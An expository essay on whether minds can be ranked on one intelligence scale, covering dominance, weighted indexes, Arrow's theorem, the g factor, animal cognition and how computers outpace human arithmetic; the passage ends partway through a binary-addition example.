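# Whether intelligence is a single ranking, and why computers already beat humans at calculation and memory

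## What it would mean to rank minds or abilities

People usually speak of intelligence as something a creature has more or less of. A dog has more than a goldfish, an adult has more than a toddler, and a future machine may have more than any adult. Taken literally, this implies the single-scale view, that all minds can be ranked in one order from less to more intelligent. Computers don't fit this view well. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone, but nobody calls it more intelligent than a four-year-old.

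People on both sides of the dispute over whether intelligence is a single scale know that calculators beat humans at arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, attribute the single-scale view to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who himself lists calculators among the machines that outdo people in a narrow domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the view, as does the writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, find the same split among AI researchers, who range from "realists", who think intelligence is one capacity measurable in any system, to "pluralists", who think it is many capacities with no common measure.

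### Three claims that travel together

People who rank minds on a single scale, from less able to more able, usually also assume that tasks can be ranked from easy to hard, and that whoever can do a hard task can also do every easier one.

Tasks form a cumulative scale when anyone who can do a harder task can also do all the easier ones. It is also called a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who described the idea in 1944. School arithmetic comes close. A pupil who can do long division can almost certainly multiply, and a pupil who can multiply can add. On a perfect scale, the total score determines every answer. In the ten-item questionnaire Trochim uses as an example in *Guttman Scaling*, a person who scores four must have agreed with the first four statements. Perfect scales are rare, and good approximations tend to come from narrow subjects. Guttman measured how far a scale falls short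 of perfect by the share of answers that the total score predicts wrongly.

Ranking minds alone is easy, since any rule that gives each mind a number will do it. Ranking tasks alone is also easy, and can be done by counting how many people pass each one. Suppose that 80 people in 100 pass task A and 50 pass task B. Task A is then the easier task, but the 20 people who failed it may all be among the 50 who passed B. Two-fifths of the people who passed B would then have failed A.

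The strongest claim behind a single ranking of minds is that one ordering of tasks from easy to hard fits them all. People rely on this claim whenever they infer one ability from another. Someone who watches a stranger multiply eight-digit numbers in her head will assume, no doubt correctly, that she can also name the animals in a picture book. But a calculator can do only the multiplication and a four-year-old only the naming, so no ordering of these two tasks fits both.

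One reply is that such cases are exceptions to a broad agreement about what is difficult. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) defends a common scale because humans and AI systems make correlated errors, provided that researchers find a good stand-in for difficulty. That may well be so, but correlation is much weaker than a cumulative scale. It means that what is hard for people tends to be hard for machines. A machine could still do something very hard and fail at something trivial.

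### Dominance and incomparability

An example with three tasks, each marked out of 100, can show how far minds can be ranked without assuming that some tasks matter more than others. The marks are invented, and the calculator in the example is a basic model with no storage.

| | Arithmetic | Memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Child | 5 | 30 | 30 |

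One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. The adult dominates the child because the adult does better on every task. Two minds are *incomparable* if each is better than the other at some task, so that neither dominates. The calculator is incomparable with both the adult and the child.

In a *complete order*, one member of every pair stands above the other, or the two tie. If A stands above B and B above C, then A also stands above C. A *partial order* follows the same rule but leaves some pairs uncompared. Descent in a family is a partial order because it ranks grandmother, mother and daughter but not two cousins. The single-scale view needs a complete order, but dominance gives only a partial one.

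If every task is pass or fail, the tasks form a cumulative scale exactly when, in every pair of minds, one dominates the other or the two tie exactly. So anyone who holds that abilities are cumulative can rank all minds without deciding which tasks matter more. If abilities aren't cumulative, a complete ranking needs some other basis.

Dominance also depends on the list of tasks. If the child does one thing better than the adult, adding that task to the table ends the adult's dominance. But two minds that are already incomparable stay incomparable no matter how many tasks are added.

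### Weighted indexes

The usual way to pay is with weights. A *weighted index* is a single score: multiply each task score by a chosen weight, then add up. With non-negative weights that sum to 1,

index = (weight of arithmetic × arithmetic score) + (weight of memory × memory score) + (weight of planning × planning score).

Every mind now has a single score, so any two can be compared. If arithmetic has weight *w*, and memory and planning share the rest equally, the calculator scores 100*w* and the adult scores 20*w* + 60(1 − *w*), which is 60 − 40*w*. The calculator scores higher only if 100*w* > 60 − 40*w*, which means *w* must be greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

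The calculator overtakes the child more easily than the adult. The child's index is 30 − 25*w*, which the calculator passes once *w* exceeds 6/25, or 24%. With equal weights of one third each, the adult scores 46.7, the calculator 33.3 and the child 21.7. Equal weighting looks like the most neutral choice, yet it ranks a pocket calculator above a child. On these marks, anyone who ranks the child higher must give arithmetic less than 24% of the weight.

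No choice of weights ranks the child above the adult. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove more generally that one option scores at least as high as another under every possible set of weights exactly when it is at least as good on every dimension. If it is at least as good on all of them, no weighted sum can put it behind, but if it is worse on even one, it scores lower when all the weight is on that dimension.

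They also tested this on the Human Development Index, which, in the version they used, gives equal weight to health, education and standard of living. With the 2004 figures for 177 countries, 69.7% of all pairwise comparisons held under any weights, but only 4 of the 45 comparisons among the top ten countries did. Australia beat Sweden on all three dimensions, so no change in weights could reverse its lead of 0.006. Iceland's lead over the United States was twice as large, but different weights could reverse it because the United States had the higher standard of living. So dominance can be common across a wide range of cases where the dimensions rise and fall together, and still be rare among close rivals with different strengths.

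The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building such indexes of countries, says that "weights are essentially value judgements", and this applies to equal weights too. The handbook also warns that equal weighting favours whichever dimension has more tests in it. If we replace the arithmetic test in the example with two tests, addition and multiplication, and everyone gets the same mark on each as they did on arithmetic, the four equally weighted tests give the calculator 50 and the adult 40, even though neither's abilities have changed.

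This matters for AI because developers compare their systems mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score, and the most common overall score is a plain average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how easily a developer could climb a ranking by training a system for particular tasks. It finds that averaging is among the least robust rules, since large gains on relatively few tasks can be enough to change the order. A system that improves this way becomes a little more like a calculator, which is strong on only a few tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of universal intelligence, which Oldenburg and colleagues treat as a clear case of the realist position, is similarly a weighted index, but its "tasks" are all the environments in some very large space. The value an agent achieves in each environment is multiplied by that environment's weight,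 and the results are added up.

### Changing the units

An index depends on how testers record the scores as well as on how they weight them. Suppose they replace the arithmetic marks with the number of correct sums per hour, which is 1,000,000 for the calculator, 200 for the adult and 50 for the child. They could instead report the base-10 logarithm of that number, a common choice for quantities that span many orders of magnitude. In both cases, the memory and planning scores stay the same and the three weights stay equal.

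| Arithmetic reported as | Calculator's index | Adult's index | Child's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks out of 100 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 21.7 |
| Sums per hour | 333,333 | 106.7 | 36.7 |
| Logarithm of sums per hour | 2.0 | 40.8 | 20.6 |

The calculator ranks second, then first, then last, though its performance doesn't change. The adult ranks above the child in every row because the adult dominates the child. Dominance depends only on who scores higher on each task, and Foster and colleagues point out that it holds under any change of units that preserves the order of scores.

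The OECD handbook's remedy is to put all scores on a common scale before adding them. One way is to rescale each test so that the lowest scorer gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Another is to keep only the rank on each test. On the original marks, the calculator and the child tie under both methods. But both methods also make the result depend on which other minds are included. If each mind gets one point for every rival it beats on each test, the calculator and the child have two points each. If a teenager with marks of 15, 50 and 50 is added, the calculator leads the child by 3 to 2. If a dog with marks of 0, 10 and 10 is added instead, the child leads by 5 to 3. It would be strange if including a dog could settle whether a child is more intelligent than a calculator.

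Another repair is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean (here the cube root of the three marks multiplied together) gives the adult 41.6, the child 16.5 and the calculator 0, which roughly matches common sense. The handbook recommends this kind of index to people who don't want a surplus in one place to make up fully for a deficit in another. But a zero on any task makes the whole score zero. If we add interpreting sonar, a task at which bats excel, and give both humans 0 for it, the adult and the child drop to 0 alongside the calculator. Perhaps sonar doesn't belong on the list, but leaving a task off is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

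### Better on most tests

An alternative to combining scores is to call one mind more able than another if it does better on most tests. This weights every test equally, but it avoids adding scores in different units, such as sums per hour and marks for planning. Adding a third mind to the comparison also can't change how the first two rank against each other.

Comparing people by who does better on most tests can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara take three tests. From best to worst, the order is Ana, Ben, Cara on arithmetic; Ben, Cara, Ana on memory; and Cara, Ana, Ben on planning. Ana beats Ben on arithmetic and planning, Ben beats Cara on arithmetic and memory, and Cara beats Ana on memory and planning. Each of them loses to someone else on two of the three tests, so no one ranks first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 for voters choosing among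 candidates; here the tests correspond to the voters.

It happens with real machines. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked at results for 23 language models (AI systems trained to predict text, and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks) on a benchmark of 57 school and university subjects. In formal logic, they compared three of the models on accuracy, on speed and on the brevity of the output:

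| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A search across sets of three such measures found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. These models are old, and a short output is hardly a mental ability, so the results show that circles occur in practice but not that they are common among mental abilities. The same data also contain a real example like that of the dog and the teenager. Ranking 15 models on world history by their average rank put Claude 3 Opus above GPT-3.5, but adding a sixteenth model, less accurate than all the others, reversed the two.

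Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer rule for combining rankings escapes every problem of this kind. Given at least three candidates and two or more voters, no rule can do all of the following:

- produce a complete order, whatever the individual rankings look like;
- put A above B whenever every voter does;
- make the verdict on A and B depend only on how the voters rank those two;
- avoid handing the whole decision to a single voter.

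Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, applies this to the question "Who is more intelligent, A or B?" by treating environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earns more reward in it. A single environment would be a poor basis for the decision, because Alexander shows that for any agent and any environment, a second agent can earn exactly the same reward by replaying the first agent's moves and ignoring everything it observes. With infinitely many environments, Arrow's result no longer applies, and fair rules exist. But these rules rely on a mathematical object, the free ultrafilter, of which nobody can construct an explicit example, so they are little help in comparing a calculator with a child.

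The more practical way around Arrow's result is to check the actual data, because the result covers every conceivable pattern of rankings and the real pattern may be easier to combine. Majority verdicts never form a cycle if the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks one point highest and ranks models lower the further they are from that point. Gordienko and colleagues found such a line for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. Whether "better on most tests" gives a proper ranking therefore has to be checked case by case.

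Comparative words can still make sense for qualities with several dimensions, as "healthier than" does. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, imagine Bill, who has excellent muscles and joints and a mediocre heart, and a long series of possible versions of Suzy. Every version has somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first is plainly less healthy than Bill and the last is plainly at least as healthy, but there is no obvious point at which the comparison changes. Some philosophers conclude that for the versions in the middle, neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards the view that one of them always is, but it is vague which.

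If they are right, the single-scale view isn't refuted just because neither of two minds dominates the other, meaning that neither is at least as good at everything. There could still be a complete ranking in which some comparisons are vague. Suppose there were a row of calculators, each slightly better than the last at memory and planning, starting with an ordinary desk calculator. Almost everyone would agree that a child is more intelligent than the first one, but somewhere along the row people would stop agreeing.

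## Test scores of people and of animals

The best evidence for a single scale comes from comparing people with one another. A calculator is superb at one thing and useless at the rest, but people's abilities tend to go together. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes mentally, repeating digits backwards and finding the rule behind a row of figures. Psychologists call this the positive manifold: across a population, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other in this way.)

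Scores on different IQ tests have a strong tendency to correlate positively, but there are exceptions. *g versus c* points to an archive of hundreds of correlation tables from IQ tests, many of which include some correlations near zero or below it. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues reject the usual explanation for the tendency, but even they treat the tendency itself as well established.

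### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported testing 24 children at a village school on how finely they could tell apart lights, weights and musical notes. He also had three people grade the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense test and a grading were positive, with a low of 0.25 and an average of 0.38.

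Random error in a test lowers its correlations with other tests. To correct for this, Spearman divided the average correlation between the gradings and the sense tests (0.38) by the square root of the product of two other averages, the correlation among the three gradings (0.55) and the correlation among the three sense tests (0.25). The result was about 1. He concluded that whatever the gradings had in common was exactly what the sense tests had in common. To check his formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the formula raised this to 1, which was correct because they had aimed at the same bands.

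Twenty-four children are too few for such an exact conclusion, and Spearman had to guess the size of some of the errors. He also found an exception at a second school, where the ability shared by two Latin exercises overlapped only partly with the ability shared by two French ones. Later psychologists accepted his positive correlations but gave up the idea that a single factor could explain all of them.

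### From a table of correlations to one score

At the second school, Spearman compared the boys' results in four subjects:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 |

A common way to reduce such a table to one score is to find its *first principal component*, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation among those tested. Researchers first rescale the tests so that each has the same average and the same variance (a measure of spread), which they set to 1. The weights then come from the table:

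1. Start by giving every subject a weight of 1.
2. For each subject, multiply the correlations in its row by the weights and add them up. In the first round this gives 3.31 for classics, 3.17 for French, 3.09 for English and 3.01 for mathematics.
3. Use these sums as the new weights, and repeat until their proportions stop changing.

The proportions settle quickly at 1 for classics, 0.96 for French, 0.93 for English and 0.90 for mathematics. After that, each round multiplies every weight by 3.15. The four rescaled tests have a total variance of 4, so the component accounts for 3.15/4, or 79%, of the variation.

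That share is unusually high because the four subjects are so alike. Adding Spearman's figures for musical talent and for telling notes apart lowers it to 68%. For modern intelligence tests with more varied content, the share is usually 40 to 60% (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, 2021). If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, so ten tests correlating at 0.45 would give about 50%.

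Psychologists use the term *g factor*, or *g*, for the single statistical factor that sums up what a set of mental tests have in common in a population. Some measure it with the first principal component. Others use factor analysis, which excludes what is specific to each test and therefore gives a lower share of the variance. In four tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the first principal component captured 55% of the variance and a general factor from factor analysis captured 40%, according to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*.

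A score on the first component is a weighted index whose weights come from the correlations between tests, so nobody has to decide how much arithmetic matters relative to memory. Somebody still has to choose the tests, but among people the choice matters little as long as the tests are varied. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites correlations above 0.95 between the *g* factors from independently built sets of tests, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* concludes that changing the tests makes little difference to how people rank. So *g* is much less arbitrary than the index that ranked a calculator above a child.

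### The abilities beneath *g*

Some tests correlate more closely than *g* alone would predict. Vocabulary scores, for instance, correlate more closely with reading comprehension than with rotating shapes. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that there was no general ability, only seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, number, perceptual speed, inductive reasoning, memory and spatial visualisation. But these abilities also correlated with one another, as Thurstone eventually accepted.

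The usual compromise is a hierarchy. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 400 sets of test data for a 1993 book, put *g* at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists have since merged his scheme with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of most major intelligence tests. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists the eight broad abilities the theory usually includes. The example tasks here are only illustrations.

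| Broad ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | Explaining what a word means |
| Fluid reasoning | Finding the rule in a series of unfamiliar figures |
| Working memory | Repeating a list of digits backwards |
| Learning efficiency | Learning which name goes with which face |
| Retrieval fluency | Naming as many animals as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after a rotation |
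| Auditory processing | Telling similar speech sounds apart |
| Processing speed | Crossing out every copy of a symbol on a page |

The name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory" suggests more agreement between Horn and Carroll than there was. McGrew, who worked with both men, explains in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that a test author proposed the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that matched nothing in the brain. Carroll thought it probably did match something, but admitted that nobody had proved it. Both could still use the same list of broad abilities. Researchers can also use the list to profile AI systems, and some have used it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human across most mental tasks.

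Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, made the best-known case against a general ability in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature. Part of his evidence was that brain damage can destroy one skill while sparing others, and that some people are prodigies in a single field.

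Test scores don't support Gardner's claim that the eight intelligences are independent. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each intelligence. Scores on the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests were correlated, and most of these tests were strongly related to *g*. The link was weaker for bodily skill and for some of the musical and intrapersonal tests. Gardner replied that such tests rely too heavily on language and logic to measure the other intelligences fairly. That may explain some of the overlap, but he hasn't produced a set of fairer tests on which the correlations disappear. At the second school Spearman studied, even musical talent correlated at 0.63 with classics and 0.51 with mathematics.

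The cases of brain damage are better evidence that different skills use different parts of the brain. But such skills can still be correlated across a population. Similarly, an injury can disable a person's arms without affecting their legs, yet people with strong arms usually have strong legs.

### Why the scores go together

Spearman's explanation was that all the tests draw on one underlying capacity, which he later described as mental energy. Arthur Jensen, the most prominent defender of this view in the late twentieth century, called *g* "a distillate of the common source of individual differences". On this view, *g* resembles temperature, which makes the readings of several cheap thermometers rise and fall together.

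Researchers have suggested that the common cause might be brain size, working memory (the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once) or the brain's processing speed. They suggested speed because people with higher test scores also tend to react a little faster. All three seem to be related to intelligence, but none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) count this lack of agreement after a century of research as the main objection to a common cause.

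The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that Spearman's pattern of correlations could arise without a general factor. In Thomson's later version, the mind contains many small, independent processes, and each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important processes and every test uses a random half. Any two tests will then share about 250 of their 500 processes, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no process is used in every test.

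Jensen objected to Thomson's model on two grounds. Some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, though under the model they should use few processes, and brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact. van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings behind these objections are robust. Test scores alone can't settle the matter. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds the two statistically indistinguishable.

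Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, think the most widely shared of the overlapping processes are those that keep attention on a goal and protect it from distraction. If attention fails, skill at the particular task can't make up for it. Suppose a puzzle requires both attention and spatial skill, and someone has a 50% chance of meeting the demand on attention and a 90% chance of meeting the spatial one. Their chance of solving it is then 45%, and perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50%. Poor attention therefore lowers scores on all sorts of tests, while people with good attention differ mainly in their more specific skills.

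This fits the finding that correlations between tests are stronger among people with low scores than among people with high scores. It also fits the finding that remembering the last words of a series of sentences while reading them predicts intelligence better than remembering a list of words, perhaps because it demands more control of attention. But Conway and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't yet specify the attention processes at its centre or how they work together.

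Abilities might also help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason about a problem, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism and compare the mind to a lake. If the clearer lakes in a region also have more fish and more kinds of plants, the way the parts of a healthy ecosystem support one another can explain the pattern without a general "lake quality".

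In their model, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities raise the level at which it stops:

final level = own limit + (strength of help × final level of each helping ability, added up).

Suppose there are only two abilities, their limits are unrelated but vary equally across people, and each helps the other with a strength *m* of 0.25. The correlation between their final levels is then 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), or 0.47. So a fairly modest amount of mutual help can produce a correlation of the size that psychologists usually find.

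Some direct evidence supports this. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* found that people who began with better vocabularies later improved more at reasoning, and vice versa. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. But the effects in the older group were small. Initial vocabulary accounted for about 4% of the differences in reasoning gains, and initial reasoning for about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains. Both studies also tested this pattern for only two of the mind's many abilities.

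More than one of these explanations may be right. Which ones are right hardly matters for ranking people, because the scores are the same either way, but it matters a great deal for extending the ranking to dogs and computers. If *g* measures one real quantity, as a thermometer does, then it makes sense to ask how much of it a dog has. Kovacs and Conway think *g* is more like socioeconomic status, which sums up income, education and social position but doesn't cause any of them. If they are right, a dog has no *g*, just as it has no socioeconomic status, and a researcher who wanted to score dogs would have to invent a new index.

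### What *g* can and can't rank

Within a human population, *g* gives a useful rough ranking. It helps predict school results, job performance and health. If two people's scores are far apart, the higher scorer will probably do better on most mental tests, including ones neither has taken.

But a person with a higher *g* often doesn't do better on every test. Suppose that ten tests all correlate at 0.5, which puts the first component's share at 55%, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that one of two randomly chosen people dominates the other, by doing better on all ten tests, is 2/11, or about 18%. (The ten gaps between their scores behave like ten independent random numbers, each minus the same eleventh, so one person leads on every test only if the eleventh number is the smallest or the largest.) The other pairs, roughly four in five, are incomparable. If the tests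 were unrelated, the chance of dominance would be 0.2%, so the positive manifold makes it about ninety times as common. Since the correlations weaken among high scorers, dominance is probably even rarer among them, much as it was among the most developed countries in the Human Development Index.

The weights in *g* don't rank abilities either. A test gets a high weight if it correlates well with the others, whether or not it is difficult or important. In Spearman's table classics has the highest weight and mathematics the lowest, but this doesn't mean that Latin takes more intelligence than algebra. Repeating digits backwards is harder than repeating them forwards and more closely related to *g*, but equally difficult tests can differ widely in how closely they relate to it.

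More importantly for machines, *g* reflects only how people differ. Almost every adult can recognise a cat, follow a simple story and walk across a cluttered room. Scores on a task that everyone passes don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores and don't contribute to *g*. Yet these abilities are among those a calculator most obviously lacks. Intelligence tests can leave them out because testers can safely assume that the person taking the test has them.

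Adding other kinds of minds to the population can also change *g* completely. Suppose arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate at 0.5 among people, and we add an equal number of identical calculators that score four standard deviations above the human average in arithmetic and four below it in vocabulary. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The correlation in the combined group would be −0.83. The first principal component would then give the two tests opposite signs, so people would gain points for doing badly on one of them. Researchers can calculate a first component for any group, and Krakauer found a strong one among language models, but a high score in one group doesn't show where the test-taker would rank in another.

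### The ladder of nature

People ranked animals long before anyone tested them. The *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, has roots in Aristotle and puts simple creatures at the bottom and humans at the top. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell accused comparative psychologists of still relying on it. Researchers would test a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey and treat the results as a record of how intelligence had evolved towards humans. But monkeys aren't descended from cats, or cats from rats. These are all living animals on separate branches of the evolutionary tree.

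In The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that every living species is equally evolved, and that "likewise" there is no ladder of intelligence. The first claim is a good reason not to treat a series of living animals as an evolutionary history, but it doesn't establish the second. Cousins aren't descended from one another, but they can still be ranked by height. Whether animals can be ranked by intelligence depends on how they perform.

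Some evidence supports a general factor within species. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that mice that learned one quickly tended to learn the others quickly too. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variance, close to the usual human range. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* also reports a general factor in birds.

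The results for chimpanzees conflict. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave 106 chimpanzees a wide range of tasks and found no general factor. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees a similar set of tasks and did find one, and they estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it. A later analysis of animal studies by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) found an average correlation of only 0.19 across 555 pairs of measures. If five tests all correlated with each other at 0.19, the first component would account for about 35% of the variation in scores, even though each test would predict the others poorly. It would account for at least 20% even if the tests were completely unrelated. So a seemingly high percentage from a few tasks may be only weak evidence of a general factor.

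Comparisons between species have produced stronger patterns. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) collected published reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. After adjusting for how much each species had been studied, they found that species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. Great apes also usually do better than other primates on a range of laboratory tasks. A rough ranking may therefore be possible among primates, which are close relatives with similar hands and eyes. It's much less clear which tasks would be fair to a chimpanzee, an octopus and a bee.

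Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017. They concluded that it was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor reflected a real general ability. Some critics thought even this conclusion was too strong. David Shuker and colleagues argued that researchers can't infer from a pattern in test scores how a mind works or how it evolved. Franck Ramus thought general intelligence might emerge from many separate abilities, each useful on its own, in which case it need not have evolved as a single ability. The dispute about human intelligence is largely the same, but researchers have more data on humans.

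### Caching birds and a chimpanzee with numbers

Although abilities generally tend to go together, some species specialize in one. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and lives on them through the winter and spring. In a laboratory study by Russell Balda and Alan Kamil (1992), nutcrackers could still find their hidden seeds at better than chance after 285 days.

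Deborah Olson and colleagues (1995) compared the memory of nutcrackers with that of three related species of jay. The birds saw either a location or a colour on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick the one they hadn't seen before. Nutcrackers did best at remembering locations, but two of the jay species did better with colours. So nutcrackers can't be ranked above or below those two species, even on two closely matched tests of memory.

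It isn't clear that such animals also beat humans. The Technium says that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, but cites no source. Experiments have shown less than that. Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman (1991) let grey squirrels bury ten hazelnuts each, and the squirrels could return to their own nuts, rather than other squirrels', up to 12 days later. Most people could probably do the same. The nutcracker is more likely to beat humans, but a fair test would require people to hide thousands of seeds on a mountainside and find them from memory in spring.

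Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) tested chimpanzees and humans on the same task. Five numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the participant had to touch in the numerical order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, and a group of university students both got about 80% of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes around the screen, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Many people took this as proof that a chimpanzee had a better working memory than humans.

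But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) let two people train on the task, and their accuracy at 210 milliseconds rose to match Ayumu's. So humans can reach that level, though a study of two people can't show how easily most would. Practice explains why the students lost to Ayumu, but not why he did so much better than his mother, Ai. She also had years of experience with numerals, yet she did no better than the untrained students at the shortest exposure.

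## Arithmetic

Two people matched a chimpanzee at remembering numerals after practising, but no amount of practice could make anyone as good as a computer at arithmetic. Aaryan Shukla, a 14-year-old from Maharashtra in India, started training at six and practises five or six hours a day. Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025) lists six records he set in a single day. He added 100 four-digit numbers in 30.9 seconds, or about three additions a second, and multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35 seconds, or 15.5 seconds a pair.

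ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was already far faster than Shukla when its builders at the University of Pennsylvania unveiled it in 1946. It took 200 microseconds to add two ten-digit numbers and 2.6 milliseconds to multiply them, according to *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961). That was roughly 1,600 times as fast at addition and 6,000 times as fast at multiplication. Its units could also work in parallel, which raised the limit to 50,000 additions a second, according to *ENIAC Turns 75* in Communications of the ACM.

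Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, a chip introduced in 2022, gives a peak of about 34 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. The figure counts a multiplication and an addition done together as two operations, so the peak for additions alone is about 17 trillion a second.

| | Additions per second | Compared with Shukla |
|---|---|---|
| Aaryan Shukla | 3.2 | 1 |
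| ENIAC, one addition at a time | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| ENIAC, working in parallel | 50,000 | 16,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 17 trillion | 5 trillion |

The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which told gunners what angle to use for a given distance. Each table required many trajectories. By Weik's account, a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out a 60-second trajectory, a mechanical differential analyser took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds, half the shell's time in the air. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* says the person took 12 hours, and the American Physical Society says 20 in one passage and up to 40 in another. By these figures, ENIAC was between 1,400 and 4,800 times as fast as a person. At first, though, its operators needed weeks to set up and check each new kind of problem, so ENIAC saved time only when they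 ran the same calculation many times.

Entering numbers into a machine takes time too. Adding 100 four-digit numbers on a pocket calculator takes 500 key presses, so its user would have to press 16 keys a second to keep up with Shukla. He can therefore do long additions faster than a person with a calculator, although the calculator itself adds faster than he does. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes only 18 key presses, which most people can manage in 15 seconds.

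### One sum in a circuit and in a head

Computers add in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. The columns stand for ones, twos, fours, eights and so on, so 13 is 1101 and 7 is 0111. In each column, a small circuit called a full adder takes three inputs: a digit from each number and the carry from the column to the right. It writes 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two of them are. For 13 + 7 the steps are:

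| Column | Digit of 13 | Digit of 7 | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sixteens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

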